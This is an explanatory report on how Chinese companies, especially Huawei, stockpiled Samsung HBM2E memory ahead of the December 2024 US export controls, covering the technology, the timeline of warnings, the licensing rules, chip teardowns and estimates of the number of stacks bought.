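# Chinese stockpiling of Samsung high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 US export controls

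## What is high-bandwidth memory, and why would a chipmaker store it?

During 2024, Huawei, Baidu, Tencent and several smaller Chinese companies bought large quantities of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, from South Korea's Samsung Electronics. *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024) reported in August that the companies had been increasing their orders since early that year because they expected the United States to cut off the supply. The United States announced the restriction on 2 December 2024 and gave exporters until 31 December to comply. Industry analysts Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Samsung shipped seven million units to China between those dates. The purchases matter because Huawei, China's leading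 designer of AI chips, has since had more processors than memory to go with them.

### How memory becomes part of an AI chip

The main memory of an ordinary computer is DRAM, which sits on separate chips and exchanges data with the processor across a circuit board, through fairly narrow channels. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) also uses DRAM, but the manufacturer piles several DRAM dies (a die is a single piece of silicon circuitry) on top of a base die that passes data between the pile and the processor. Thousands of tiny holes etched through the DRAM dies and filled with metal, called through-silicon vias, carry signals and power between the layers. Each finished pile is called a stack, which is the unit that buyers order and analysts count.

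Most of the Chinese demand in 2024 was for a type called HBM2E. Samsung's version has eight 16-gigabit DRAM dies, for a total of 128 gigabits, or 16 gigabytes (GB). Each die has more than 5,600 of the vertical holes, and the whole stack has more than 40,000 connections, according to the launch text in I-Connect007's *Samsung to Advance High Performance Computing Systems*.

Stacking is hard because failures compound. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) gives the example of a process in which each layer bonds successfully 99% of the time. An eight-layer stack then has a 0.99⁸, or about 92%, chance of bonding correctly, before counting defects in the dies themselves. Only three firms have mastered the process at scale: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Together they account for 97% of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth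 Memory* (2026). Yang and colleagues reported that Micron had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023 and that SK hynix had already sold its whole 2024 output, which left Chinese buyers with Samsung. China's manufacturers were at the time still developing HBM2, a generation that South Korean companies had first produced in 2016.

A stack is usable only after a packaging plant joins it to a logic die, which does the computing. The two sit side by side on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with very dense wiring. A recent stack needs more than a thousand wires to the logic die, and a circuit board cannot hold wires fine enough to fit that many. The stack also has to sit right against the edge of the logic die to keep delay and energy use down. That edge is short, and the chip's other connections take up part of it, so only a limited number of stacks fit and the speed of each one matters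 a good deal. The complete package, with its logic dies, stacks and interposer, is an accelerator.

Huawei's accelerators are called Ascend. The 910B was the main model in 2024, and the 910C, which combines two logic dies with eight HBM stacks, took over in 2025. Huawei was already using Samsung's HBM2E in Ascend accelerators by August 2024, according to one of Yang and colleagues' sources.

### Why processors stand idle without it

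A large language model answers a prompt in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt at once. The chip uses each number it loads from memory in many calculations, so the speed of this phase depends on how fast the chip can do arithmetic. The model then generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, from memory again.

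Nvidia's H100 accelerator, which first shipped in 2022, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers but can read only about 3 trillion bytes a second from its memory. Its arithmetic units therefore stay busy only if the chip performs about 330 operations for each byte it reads. Generating one token uses each 16-bit weight, which is two bytes long, in one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte. A chip serving a single user this way would use about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity.

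Operators recover part of the loss by serving many users together, because the chip then reads the weights once for all of them. But the model also keeps a cache of intermediate results for each conversation, and the chip must read every user's cache separately. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) states that the step that uses this cache remains limited by memory bandwidth however many users share the chip. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts the utilisation of arithmetic units on data-centre chips at a single-digit percentage during token generation.

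For this kind of work, faster memory helps much more than a faster logic die. Prompt processing is the exception, and Huawei has since designed a chip for it, the Ascend 950PR of 2026. The chip reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes (TB) a second, half the rate of the 910C, and probably uses no HBM. Epoch AI, a research institute, says Huawei chose this design because HBM was scarce, while slower memory was available in volume from a Chinese supplier and would hurt prompt processing least. Huawei is keeping its HBM for the 950DT, a sister model meant for workloads that depend on bandwidth.

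### Where HBM2E stood in 2024

From HBM2 to HBM3E, every generation has had 1,024 data lines per stack, and most of the gain in bandwidth has come from running each line faster. Samsung's HBM2E moves 3.2 gigabits a second on each line, or 410 GB a second per stack. The company's previous HBM2 part moved 307 GB a second and held half as much data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Preps Mass Production of Flashbolt HBM2E DRAM*.

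| Generation | Capacity per stack | Bandwidth per stack | Position in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 8 GB | 307 GB/s | Under development in China |
| **HBM2E** | **16 GB** | **410 GB/s** | **The type most Chinese buyers sought** |
| HBM3 | 16 or 24 GB | up to 819 GB/s | Used in Nvidia's H100 |
| HBM3E | 24 or 36 GB | about 1,000 to 1,200 GB/s | The most advanced type on sale |

The first two rows describe Samsung's own products; the figures for HBM3 and HBM3E vary somewhat from maker to maker.

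HBM2E was two generations behind the best memory on the market and had somewhat more than a third of its bandwidth. It was still worth having, because a designer can make up for slower stacks by using more of them. Eight HBM2E stacks deliver about 3.3 TB a second, roughly what the H100 gets from five stacks of HBM3. But Huawei then needs more stacks for each accelerator, and each additional stack is another part that can go wrong in assembly.

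### What makes a stack storable, and what limits its use

Logic dies and HBM come from different factories, usually owned by different companies, and are combined only at packaging, late in production. The memory is already finished by then. Shilov (2019), in *Samsung HBM2E ‘Flashbolt’ Memory for GPUs*, calls Samsung's stacks "known good stacked die", a trade term meaning that the maker has tested the assembled stack and found it working. A buyer can therefore store the stacks until its logic dies arrive, and can buy them before it has made those dies or even decided how many to make.

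The outlay is also small by the industry's standards. AI Frontiers values seven million stacks at more than $1 billion, or roughly $150 each. Running out would cost Huawei far more, because it had also stockpiled logic dies, which could not become accelerators without memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in breach of US export controls. A company in that position has good reason to buy more stacks than its packaging lines can immediately use, particularly if it thinks the seller will soon have to stop supplying them.

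The US rule of 2 December, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), applies to HBM exported as a stand-alone commodity, before it is packaged with a processor. Memory already packaged with a processor remains under the existing controls on processors. The bureau, which writes and enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, said it wanted to prevent China from producing advanced chips that incorporate HBM. The control covers every type of HBM stack then in production, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), so it included HBM2E despite its age.

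Stored memory can become outdated, however, as newer accelerators need more capacity and bandwidth from each stack. The Ascend 950DT holds four stacks with a total bandwidth of about 4 TB a second, and even the smaller version of the chip has 96 GB of memory. Four of the stored HBM2E stacks would provide only 64 GB and 1.6 TB a second.

A designer cannot fit older memory to a newer chip just by accepting lower performance, because the logic die contains a controller built for a particular type of memory and the interposer's wiring has to match. HBM3, for instance, divides its 1,024 data lines into sixteen channels, where HBM2E has eight. A company with a stockpile of HBM2E therefore has to keep making a chip designed for it or redesign a newer one around it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to keep making the older chip, using its remaining Samsung memory in additional 910Cs during 2026, even with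 the 950 series in production. If that is right, stacks bought in 2024 will have remained useful for two years, but only in the older product.

If an accelerator fails after packaging, the manufacturer normally also loses the memory in it along with the logic dies, so some of the stacks taken from storage never end up in a working chip.

### Purchases and stockpiles

Published figures for Chinese HBM often run together two quantities that can differ by millions of stacks. Cumulative purchases are all the stacks that buyers acquired over some period, whatever happened to them afterwards. A stockpile is what the buyers still have on a given date:

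*stockpile = cumulative purchases − stacks already used, including those lost in failed packages*

A stockpile equals the stock held before the purchase count began, plus cumulative purchases, minus the stacks used. It shrinks whenever packaging lines use stacks faster than new ones arrive, even though cumulative purchases can only rise. Huawei was making Ascend chips throughout 2024 while it was buying stacks.

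The figure of 13 million stacks shows how easily purchases and stockpiles get confused. Patel and colleagues use it for the total that China had procured from Samsung and other suppliers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an article from the same research firm, gives it as the quantity that Huawei had been able to "stockpile". That wording suggests that all 13 million stacks were in storage at one time. It also attributes to one company what Patel and colleagues attribute to the whole country.

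Epoch AI's analysts start from the same 13 million stacks and assume that 80% went to Huawei. After subtracting the memory Huawei used in production in late 2024 and 2025, they estimate that enough was left at the start of 2026 for 280,000 units of the 910C. If one package in five fails, as they assume, that is about 2.8 million stacks, a little over a fifth of the original 13 million. The result depends heavily on the assumed share and failure rate, but no plausible value of either would leave all 13 million stacks unused after a year of production.

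Some estimates describe a stock in the strict sense, meaning memory still in hand after any earlier use. TrendForce, a market research firm, relays one from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Huawei had set aside enough HBM for more than a year of production. Converting that to a number of stacks requires knowing how many accelerators a year the think tank assumed.

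## How much warning did buyers have, and what could they still buy?

The size of the stockpile depended partly on how long Chinese companies had to build it. AI Frontiers says they had nine months' warning, while the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, says they had nearly six. IFP counts only up to the announcement on 2 December 2024, so its figure excludes the four weeks when the rule was public but exporters did not yet need a licence.

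### From the first reports to the deadline

| Date | Event | What buyers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Chinese companies begin ordering more HBM from Samsung | |
| 11 June | Bloomberg reports that Washington is weighing more limits on China's access to AI chips | New restrictions were possible |
| Week of 29 July | Reuters reports that a package of controls is due in August and should include HBM | HBM was a target, but the limits were unknown |
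| 6 August | Reuters reports that Chinese companies are stockpiling Samsung's HBM | Competitors were already building stocks |
| 31 August | The expected month ends without a rule | The date was uncertain |
| 2 December | The Bureau of Industry and Security posts the rule, which takes effect the same day | The exact limits and the deadline |
| 31 December | Exporters must comply with the HBM control | |
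| 3 February 2025 | Certain shipments already under way must be complete | |

IFP counts the warning period from 11 June 2024, when Bloomberg published *US Weighs More Limits on China's Access to Chips Needed for AI*, by Mackenzie Hawkins and Ian King. The controls followed on 2 December, 174 days (5.7 months) later. IFP treats the report as a leak of plans to control HBM in particular, though the headline refers to AI chips in general.

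The nine-month figure is harder to trace. Nine months before the announcement was early March 2024, and nine months before the compliance date was the end of that month. AI Frontiers attributes the signals to the US government but does not identify a statement, leak or article as the starting point. The bureau issued a rule on 4 April, but that rule corrected and clarified the 2023 controls on processors and chipmaking equipment, which had not restricted HBM for China as a whole. Unlike the six-month figure, nine months of public warning has no dated report to support it. The figure fits the buyers' behaviour better and may measure how long they had been preparing. Patel and colleagues say only that the government and the media had advertised the restrictions for "many months".

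Buyers got a more specific warning in the week of 29 July, when Reuters reported that its sources expected a package of controls within weeks, including parameters for restricting HBM. On 6 August, Yang and colleagues could not determine what those parameters would be. The Commerce Department declined to comment. The week before, it had said publicly only that it was continually assessing threats and updating its controls.

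The package then came at least three months late. Samsung could keep selling throughout the autumn, and its customers had good reason to think that HBM was a target, but they did not know which generations the United States would restrict, or when. Ordering extra HBM2E in September was risky because the rule might have applied only to newer memory, leaving buyers with a costly surplus of memory they could still buy freely. After the announcement on 2 December, buyers knew that HBM2E was covered and by what date it had to ship.

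### Orders that came before the reports

Chinese companies were already buying heavily before the press reported any of this. One of Yang and colleagues' sources said that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. All but the last three weeks of that period came before the Bloomberg report.

The sources, speaking in August just after Reuters had reported the plan, attributed the stockpiling to the expected US restrictions. That motive was clear by then, but it may explain less about orders from January or February.

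Earlier controls gave buyers reason to guess that HBM might be restricted next. The United States had restricted AI processors and advanced chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and tightened both controls a year later. Chinese companies' own processors depended on imported memory, which made it an obvious candidate for the next restriction. Neither round put a country-wide limit on HBM, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, so Chinese companies could still acquire it in very large volumes.

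Designers had also seen supply end abruptly. In March 2023 Nvidia announced the H800, a version of its H100 processor modified to comply with the 2022 limits. According to IFP, the US government told Nvidia on 23 October that year to stop exporting it immediately. Chinese buyers also lost Micron as an HBM supplier in 2023.

Chinese orders for Samsung's HBM would have risen even without the threat of export controls. Nori Chiou, an investment director at White Oak Capital Partners, told Reuters that demand was exceptionally high because China's own technology was immature and American AI companies had booked the other makers' capacity. ChinaTalk's *Export Controls and HBM* supports his point about China's technology. CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, had only recently begun mass production of HBM2, which put China roughly six to eight years behind the leading manufacturers. Samsung's Chinese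 customers included satellite manufacturers and Haawking, a chip-design startup, as well as the large technology companies.

Need and informed guesswork seem enough to explain the early orders. Buyers may also have had private warnings, but Yang and colleagues' sources did not mention any. Separating the motives properly would require monthly figures for both purchases and consumption, because a company that expects a shortage and a company that is expanding production will place much the same orders at first. Need is a much weaker explanation for the December shipments that Patel and colleagues report, which came after buyers had learned the exact deadline.

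### The licence requirement and its late start

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule added standalone HBM to the US list of controlled goods. Exporters need a licence to send a stack to China if its memory bandwidth density (its data rate divided by its area) exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre (GB/s/mm²). The bureau chose density over bandwidth so that designers could not avoid the control by using more stacks that were each smaller and slower.

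The control covers memory made in South Korea because of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. CSIS explains that the rule applies because Samsung and SK hynix use American equipment to make their chips.

Chinese companies had little prospect of obtaining a licence. The bureau adopted a presumption of denial for any applicant or customer that was headquartered in China or had an ultimate parent company headquartered there. Buying through a foreign subsidiary would not help. Huawei, for example, could not legally obtain advanced HBM through a subsidiary in Vietnam, according to CSIS. Companies operating in China with headquarters and parents in unrestricted countries received a presumption of approval.

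The rule took effect on 2 December, when the bureau posted it for public inspection, but some parts had a later compliance date. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists new guidance on warning signs as applying at once and the HBM controls as applying from 31 December. Samsung therefore had 29 days, from 2 to 30 December inclusive, when it could read the final rule and still ship HBM without a licence.

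The bureau said it had staggered the dates to give companies notice of the new requirements and time to classify their products correctly. US law did not require the delay because, as the bureau noted, export control rules are exempt from the usual requirements for advance notice, public comment and a delayed effective date. Whether the bureau should have acted faster depends on what buyers would have done with less time.

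### Did the rule cover HBM2E?

Patel and colleagues write that the bureau announced controls on "anything more advanced than HBM2E". Taken literally, that would mean Chinese companies could have kept buying HBM2E, the type most of them wanted, after December. Readers can check this against the definition in the rule.

Micron's *Integrating and Operating HBM2E Memory*, a technical brief on the company's own product, gives a bandwidth of 410 GB/s and maximum dimensions of 11 by 10 millimetres. The density is therefore:

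*410 GB/s ÷ (11 mm × 10 mm) = 410 ÷ 110 ≈ 3.7 GB/s/mm²*

That is almost twice the threshold of 2. Samsung's HBM2E has the same bandwidth, as Shilov reported when it was introduced, so its density will be about the same if the stack has a similar area. The stack would have to cover 205 square millimetres, nearly double Micron's maximum, to bring the density down to 2. This calculation is consistent with the rule covering every stack then in production, so HBM2E needed a licence and Patel and colleagues' description of the rule is wrong.

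The mistake may come from a second limit. The bureau created a licence exception that allows exports of HBM with a density below 3.3 GB/s/mm² without an individual licence. CSIS treats 3.3 as the real threshold for the country-wide ban. On its reading, China could still buy HBM2 under strict checks, but not HBM2E or anything newer. US officials confirmed to CSIS that they left this opening for HBM2 intentionally. Patel and colleagues would have been close to that account if they had written "more advanced than HBM2".

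HBM2E probably exceeded the second limit too, and so did not qualify for the exception, but this is less certain than that it exceeded the first. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China*, which appeared with the rule and which CSIS relied on, estimated the density of HBM2E at 3.7 to 4.6 GB/s/mm² and that of HBM2 at about 3.1. The HBM2E estimate used the fastest version, at 461 GB/s, and a guessed area of 100 to 125 square millimetres. Samsung's 410 GB/s stack would have a density of 3.28 with the larger area, just under the limit, but would be comfortably over it with Micron's dimensions. A stack only 13% larger in area than Micron's would have qualified on density.

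Even then the exception would have been of little use to a company making AI accelerators. It came with these conditions:

- The exporter had to have its headquarters in the United States or a listed partner country, and could not have a Chinese parent.
- The designer of the finished chip had to buy the memory directly, without a distributor.
- The exporter had to ship the memory straight to the packaging plant, which could not be a site in China that also produced advanced chips.
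- The finished chip generally had to stay below the performance limits for controlled processors.

If the plant's owner was not a company from the United States or a partner country, the plant also had to return the finished chips to the exporter. The exporter then had to check that the chips contained as many stacks as it had supplied. If the counts differed by more than 1%, the exporter had to stop further shipments until it had explained the difference, and if it could not explain it, it had 60 days to report the discrepancy to the bureau. The US Census Bureau's notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* describes the exception as covering "certain less advanced HBM units". Manufacturers of less powerful chips could use it to keep using HBM2, but nobody could use it to supply memory for Huawei's Ascend line.

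Patel and colleagues' estimate of Samsung's shipments rests on other evidence, so the error about HBM2E does not by itself discredit it. If anything, a December rush makes more sense under the correct reading of the rule, because buyers would have had no reason to hurry if they could still buy HBM2E in January.

### What was lawful on 1, 15 and 31 December

Take a Chinese company that was not on the Entity List, the US list of organisations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence, and that wanted Samsung's HBM2E for an AI accelerator. (Huawei was in a different position, because it had been under separate US restrictions since before 2024.)

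On 1 December the company could normally buy, without a US licence, as much as Samsung would sell it. It could also buy HBM3 or HBM3E if it found a willing supplier. Existing restrictions on particular uses and users could still make a sale unlawful, but CSIS judged that these had not limited China's supply to a strategically significant degree.

The position on 15 December was almost the same. The rule had been in effect for nearly two weeks, but exporters did not yet have to comply with its licence requirement for HBM. Sellers had eight new warning signs to watch for, which the bureau calls red flags, and had to resolve any that arose before going ahead. The buyer might also have been among the 140 organisations that, according to Covington, the bureau had added to the Entity List on 2 December.

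From 31 December Samsung needed a licence for the same sale, and the bureau would refuse one by default. A Chinese buyer could still get ordinary DRAM, which falls well short of the density threshold, and HBM2 under the conditions of the licence exception. It could also buy HBM inside a finished processor if the processor itself was legal to export. Nvidia's H20, a processor for the Chinese market that uses HBM, was still on sale there in early 2025, and IFP urged the US government to close that route.

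Some memory could also arrive after the deadline. A clause in the rule protected shipments that were aboard a carrier on 6 January 2025 to fill actual orders, as long as the export was complete by 3 February. The clause sets no earlier date by which the goods had to leave, so read literally, it might cover goods that left in the first days of January. Relying on that reading would have been a legal risk for an exporter, whereas stacks that left South Korea by 30 December needed no licence.

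## Who bought the memory, and how did it reach Huawei?

The fullest public account of the buyers is still the Reuters report that Yang and colleagues published on 6 August 2024. Their information came from three people who wanted anonymity because the subject was sensitive. Some of the claims have more support than others:

| Claim | Who told Reuters |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies, including Huawei and Baidu, were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected US restrictions | Three sources |
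| Tencent and satellite manufacturers were also buying | "The sources", with no number given |
| Demand centred on HBM2E | Sources familiar with Chinese interest in HBM |
| Restrictions could hurt Samsung more than its rivals | Sources briefed on the sales |
| China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024 | One source |
| Haawking had recently ordered HBM from Samsung | One source |
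| Huawei was using Samsung's HBM2E in its Ascend accelerator | One source |

No company confirmed or denied to Reuters that it had bought or sold the memory. The two South Korean makers declined to comment, and Micron and the four Chinese companies Reuters named did not reply.

Three people agreed on the main claim, which is good evidence that Chinese companies were buying Samsung's HBM heavily but weaker evidence of why. Reuters does not identify the sources' employers, and each source would have seen a different part of the trade. Someone at Samsung or a distributor could see orders rise but would have to guess why, while an employee of one Chinese buyer would know that company's reasons but perhaps little about anyone else's.

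The 30% figure comes from one person and is a share of revenue. HBM2E was cheaper than the newer types Samsung also made, so China's share of the stacks was probably higher. Converting either share into a quantity requires Samsung's total HBM sales, and Yang and colleagues wrote that the volume and value of the Chinese stock were hard to estimate. They also gave no breakdown by buyer. The Reuters sources neither supported nor contradicted Epoch AI's assumption that 80% of China's HBM went to Huawei.

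### Why Samsung had memory to sell

A memory maker cannot supply Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, until Nvidia has tested the memory with its processors and approved it, a process called qualification. Samsung leads the market in ordinary memory but struggled for years to qualify its HBM, as Bloomberg reported in *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Patel and colleagues say Samsung sold to Chinese customers because it had failed to get its HBM into Western accelerators. HBM2E suited those customers well because it was an established product, they had designs that used it, and Nvidia's newest processors used later generations.

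SK hynix, by contrast, had Nvidia as one of its main HBM customers. Early in 2024, SK hynix said it was adjusting its production to make more HBM3E, and by then it had sold nearly all of its 2025 output. Making older stacks for China would have used capacity that American customers were waiting for. Micron had stayed out of the Chinese HBM market since 2023, but Yang and colleagues do not say why.

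That explains why most of the orders went to Samsung, and why Reuters' sources thought Samsung had the most to lose from a restriction. Patel and colleagues also count a smaller quantity of China's HBM from other suppliers, and SK hynix's HBM2E has turned up inside a Huawei accelerator.

### Did a direct sale to Huawei need a licence?

Reuters' sources said that Huawei was stockpiling memory from Samsung, which could mean that Huawei ordered it from Samsung or got it from somebody else. The difference matters because Huawei had been on the Entity List since May 2019. It would hardly have mattered for Baidu or Tencent, which could lawfully buy HBM from Samsung for their own use until the end of 2024.

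At first the listing did little to stop a Korean company from selling Korean-made memory to Huawei, because US export controls mostly covered American goods. In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended them to chips that foreign factories made with US technology, but only if Huawei or one of its affiliates had designed or ordered the chips. Samsung designed its own memory and sold it to many customers, so Huawei could still buy it.

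The bureau closed that gap on 17 August 2020. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), a seller of foreign-made goods needs a licence when two conditions hold together:

- The goods are the direct product of certain US technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is.
- The seller knows that Huawei or a listed affiliate is a party to the transaction (as purchaser, consignee or end user, for instance), or that the goods will go into something that Huawei makes, buys or orders.

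Samsung makes its chips with American equipment, so its HBM meets the first condition. A sale to Huawei meets the second. The age of HBM2E made no difference, because the bureau had refused an industry association's request to leave out older technologies. It wanted to review every transaction. The bureau also adopted a presumption of denial, with case-by-case review only for goods that could support telecom equipment no more advanced than 4G.

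A direct sale of HBM2E to Huawei in 2024 therefore needed a US licence, which Samsung had little chance of getting. The December 2024 rule made a much greater difference to what Baidu and Tencent could buy than to what Huawei could.

The 2020 rule does not single out memory chips, and for a few weeks the Korean companies were unsure whether it applied to them. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix Hit by Additional US Sanctions on Huawei* warned that it could reach every off-the-shelf chip made with US equipment. A Samsung source quoted in KED Global's *Samsung, SK Hynix on toes as US tightens restrictions on Huawei* was more hopeful, reasoning that a rule covering memory would have caused much more noise. Yeon Won-ho, a researcher at the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy, told the same outlet that memory sales would probably need US approval. Samsung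 and SK Hynix seem to have come to agree with Yeon, since both applied to the US government for permission to keep supplying Huawei after 15 September, according to the trade site SemiMedia.

Any remaining doubt should have ended by April 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security fined the American disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million. Seagate had kept selling to Huawei after its only two competitors stopped. According to the bureau's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023), Seagate ordered or caused the unlicensed shipment of about 7.4 million foreign-made drives, worth $1.1 billion, in just over a year. Much like a stack of HBM2E, a hard drive is an ordinary storage product that Huawei had no part in designing. The fine was more than twice the bureau's estimate of Seagate's profit on the sales.

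Some accounts confuse the export rules for Huawei with those for the rest of China. In April 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei backs HBM memory manufacturing in China to sidestep crippling US sanctions* described the licence requirement and the presumption of denial as applying to HBM makers generally. That was right for sales to Huawei but, before December, too broad for sales to China as a whole. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from March 2025, makes the opposite mistake when it states that the slow rule-making gave Huawei "ample time to legally acquire" HBM. Other Chinese companies had that time, but "legally" is hard to defend for Huawei unless Samsung had a licence, which is unlikely given Samsung's repeated statements that it does no business with Huawei.

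A sale that ended with Huawei could have been lawful, at least for Samsung, because the 2020 rule depends on what the seller knows. If a Chinese company told Samsung that it wanted the stacks for its own chips, and Samsung had no reason to doubt it, Samsung did not need a licence under that rule. But Samsung could not protect itself just by failing to ask. US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer that awareness if a seller deliberately avoids the facts.

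The Chinese company would have had no such defence. The rule also covers transfers within China, so a company that lawfully bought HBM would still have needed a licence to pass it to Huawei.

### What teardowns of the Ascend 910C found

Samsung's memory did reach Huawei's accelerators, and the evidence no longer depends on Reuters' anonymous source. TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, takes chips apart to identify who made the components. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had obtained an Ascend 910C and completed its first analyses, which it released only to subscribers. In October Bloomberg published some of the results. The logic dies came from TSMC, and the memory was HBM2E, made by Samsung in one sample and SK hynix in another.

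The findings firmly establish the maker and generation of the memory, but two samples are too few to determine what proportion of Huawei's accelerators used each supplier's memory.

Huawei must have obtained the HBM2E stacks between 2020, when volume production began, and August 2025, by which time TechInsights had its first 910C. That range includes the months before the 2020 rule, the buying of 2024 and the period after the December 2024 controls. Bloomberg wrote that it was unclear when and how Huawei had obtained the memory. TSMC gave a partial answer for the logic dies, saying that they appeared to match dies TechInsights had examined in October 2024 and did not look more recently made. The published statements from Samsung and SK hynix contain nothing comparable about the stacks.

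A manufacturing date would be limited evidence of when a stack reached Huawei, because stacks can sit in a distributor's warehouse for months. One that Samsung made in November 2024 might have reached Huawei that month or the following spring. Only a date after the end of 2024 would be very informative, since the stack must then have left South Korea under the new controls.

The SK hynix stacks are harder to explain. SK hynix announced mass production of HBM2E in July 2020 and, according to The Korea Times (2023), stopped supplying Huawei that autumn. The August rule let sellers ship chips already in production until 14 September, so SK hynix could have sold Huawei mass-produced HBM2E without a licence for roughly ten weeks. Huawei may have bought some then and kept it for more than four years, but mass production would have only just begun. The stacks seem more likely to have come later,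 through another company.

Something similar had already happened with phone memory. The Asia Business Daily's *US Analysis Firm* reported that TechInsights took apart several Huawei phones in 2023, including the Mate 60 Pro, and found SK hynix chips made after 2021. Those chips were made too late to be left over from before the 2020 rule. SK hynix said it no longer did business with Huawei and opened an investigation. Daum's *Samsung Electronics denies business ties with Huawei* adds that Huawei had also used memory from Samsung, Kioxia and Micron despite the sanctions.

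Samsung said in 2023 that it had not traded with Huawei after the 2020 sanctions, and SK hynix has said that it ended all transactions with Huawei after they took effect. In October 2025, responding to the 910C findings, Samsung told Bloomberg that it "continues to strictly comply" with US export rules and has no business relationships with the entities they restrict. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies were still giving much the same answers in November 2026.

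Samsung's denials and the teardowns can both be accurate. Samsung denies dealing with restricted companies such as Huawei, but it does not deny selling HBM to other Chinese companies, and its statements do not cover what those customers did with the memory.

### The accounts of indirect supply

Two research organisations have described how they think the memory got from Samsung to Huawei. Patel and colleagues write that Samsung sold it to Chinese customers who "funneled this inventory to Huawei". They state this as fact but do not name the customers or say how much each passed on. They also write that Samsung supplied most of the stacks "directly" to China. This means only that Samsung shipped them to buyers in China, so it is unclear how many intermediaries handled the memory afterwards.

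CSIS is more tentative. Its industry sources said that Huawei's stockpile came mostly from Samsung memory bought before the December controls, "potentially via shell companies". It is unclear whether the guess about shell companies came from the sources or from Gregory Allen, who wrote the analysis.

The two accounts may describe the same trade, but a shell company would have looked different to Samsung than an ordinary customer. A shell exists to hide the real buyer and usually has no products of its own, so a large order from one should make the seller ask where the memory will be used. An established chip designer has an obvious reason to order HBM, so Samsung could have checked such a customer carefully and still not found out that half the order was going elsewhere.

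In either case the intermediary needed a way to buy from Samsung. Brokers trade ordinary memory chips freely, which probably made phone memory fairly easy to divert. But HBM was not sold on the open spot market in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. A buyer had to order from the maker or an authorised distributor, such as CoAsia Electronics, which TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* identifies as Samsung's HBM distributor in Greater China. Large purchases through those channels should have left orders, invoices and shipping documents naming a customer. An investigator with access to Samsung's or its distributors' records could probably trace a good part of the 2024 sales as far as the first buyer. Neither Patel and colleagues nor CSIS cites such records for the sales they describe.

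The case for intermediaries rests instead on how well they fit the known facts. Huawei had Samsung's memory, Samsung could not lawfully sell it to Huawei without a licence, and a knowing direct sale would have risked a penalty like Seagate's. Huawei and its partners also got other restricted goods through companies that were free to buy them, and those cases are well documented.

The closest parallel is how Huawei got the logic dies for the same accelerators. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. A chip designer called Sophgo then ordered millions of dies from TSMC without disclosing that it would resell them to Huawei. TSMC eventually cut Sophgo off and reported it to the US government, which sanctioned Sophgo. If Huawei could get its dies this way, it had the contacts and the motive to get memory for them by similar means.

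Chipmaking equipment followed a different route. CSIS's sources described two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, that bought American tools after telling the suppliers they would make only less advanced chips. Both denied any affiliation with Huawei. They never used some of the equipment, and in late 2024 they negotiated its sale to SMIC, which makes Huawei's logic dies in China. One source summed up their approach as "buy everything you can, while you can". The companies may have wanted the tools for themselves at first. A chip designer that bought too much HBM in 2024 could similarly have sold its surplus to Huawei, without having planned to when it ordered.

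These cases make it most likely that Huawei got the memory indirectly, but they do not implicate any particular buyer. Reuters' sources named Baidu, Tencent and Haawking as customers for Samsung's memory but did not accuse them of passing it on. Baidu designs its own AI chips, so it had an obvious use for HBM.

Whether Samsung's own sales were lawful depends mostly on how much it knew, which neither account addresses directly. Samsung could less easily claim ignorance after 6 August 2024, because Reuters had asked it for comment on the stockpiling and had reported that Huawei was using Samsung's HBM2E in Ascend accelerators. A news report does not identify which customer is diverting a seller's goods, but it gave Samsung a reason to ask, and the company had nearly four months to do so before the announcement of the December rule and the last rush of shipments that Patel and colleagues describe.

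## How many stacks were bought?

Only the research firm SemiAnalysis has published a count of the memory that China bought before the controls. The figures of 7 million and 13 million stacks both come from the firm. Others have described the stockpile without counting it or have reused SemiAnalysis's numbers.

| Source | Date | Figure | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | August 2024 | None ("hard to estimate") | Stock in China | Anonymous sources |
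| CSIS | March 2025 | At least a year's production | Huawei's remaining stock | Industry sources |
| SemiAnalysis | April 2025 | 13 million stacks | Worded as Huawei's stockpile | Undisclosed |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 13 million, of which 11.4 million directly from Samsung | China's cumulative purchases | Undisclosed |
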